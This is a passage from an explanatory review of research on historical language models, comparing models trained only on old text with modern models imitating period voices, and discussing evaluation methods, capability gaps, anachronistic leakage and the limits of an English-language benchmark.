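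Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to keep modern influence out of that stage as well. They argue that prompting a modern model to write old-fashioned training examples isn't enough, even if every later fact is removed, because modern habits persist in its word choice. They accepted an example answer only if each of its words appeared in the pre-1913 source passage or on a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". They also measured how surprising short descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were to their models. Events after the training cutoff were more surprising to models trained on old text, while Llama 3.1, a modern model, showed little change across the whole period. This is more direct evidence of real ignorance than any refusal, but because it averages over many events, it would not reveal a few leaks.

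Models trained on period text are less capable than modern ones. On easy school science questions, the 1913 model with 7 billion parameters got 43.3 percent right and Talkie got 55.8 percent, while a modern Qwen model with 4 billion got 77.4 percent. Some of those questions assume modern knowledge, but Levine and colleagues found that removing them closed only about half of the gap between Talkie and its modern twin.

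A weak model's confusion is easy to mistake for a period outlook. The 1.2-billion-parameter model in *TimeCapsule* responded to "computer" with a description of an enlarged lung full of pus. Its developers interpret this as Victorian reasoning that led from calculation to mortality statistics to disease. But medical texts make up 7 percent of its training documents, and a small model given an unfamiliar word may simply have drifted into medical text.

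### Whether reflection can replace ignorance

Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that know a great deal and reflect on it, rather than from models kept ignorant of the present. They cite the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who held that understanding the past means bringing two outlooks together, not recovering one of them untouched. A historian doesn't have to forget the twentieth century to write well about the nineteenth. Any model that converses with a modern user also has to adapt to that user, and no authentic conversation exists between someone in 1914 and someone in 2026.

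Reasoning models chose the genuine answer over their own poor one 71 to 84 percent of the time. Generation scores have risen quickly, by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by another 28 from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6, although period writing was probably not a commercial priority.

Reflection cannot explain all of that rise. GPT-4.1 does not reason at length before answering, so something else produced the first 18 points. There was also no further rise in the latest step, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra. Recognizing a fault is easier than avoiding it. A direct test would have models criticize and rewrite their drafts, then give the results to human readers. When Liu and colleagues tried a self-check on models from 2024, it often missed the leak.

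The deeper objection is that reflection only corrects what a model can detect in its text. A reflective model can cross out "thee" and "ambiance", but it cannot easily tell whether its engineer of 1861 is slightly too sure about rifled guns, because that confidence looks like good sense in hindsight. Li and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts, where reasoning that looked clean did not prevent later knowledge from silently leaking in. A model trained only on old text has no later knowledge to hide. *Time Machine Experiments* treats this as a difference in kind between a model that acts out a limit and one that is built around it.

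The purpose of the text also matters. Underwood and colleagues recognize that a convincing reply shows only that a model can produce at least one suitable answer. That may be enough for a student's conversation with an imaginary Victorian. But a historian might want to measure how likely a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book would have been in another decade, country or genre, which requires a model whose probabilities match the period's. For now, open models trained or fine-tuned on old text are better suited to that work, though the researchers consider none of the ones they tested good enough for it.

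The benchmark covers only English, two-thirds of its questions concern the years after 1880, and published books overrepresent people with education and money, so it would not settle the question for every language, period or social group. The researchers point out that a model of people drawn at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different test, which would be very hard to build because most of those people left no writing to compare with the model's output.
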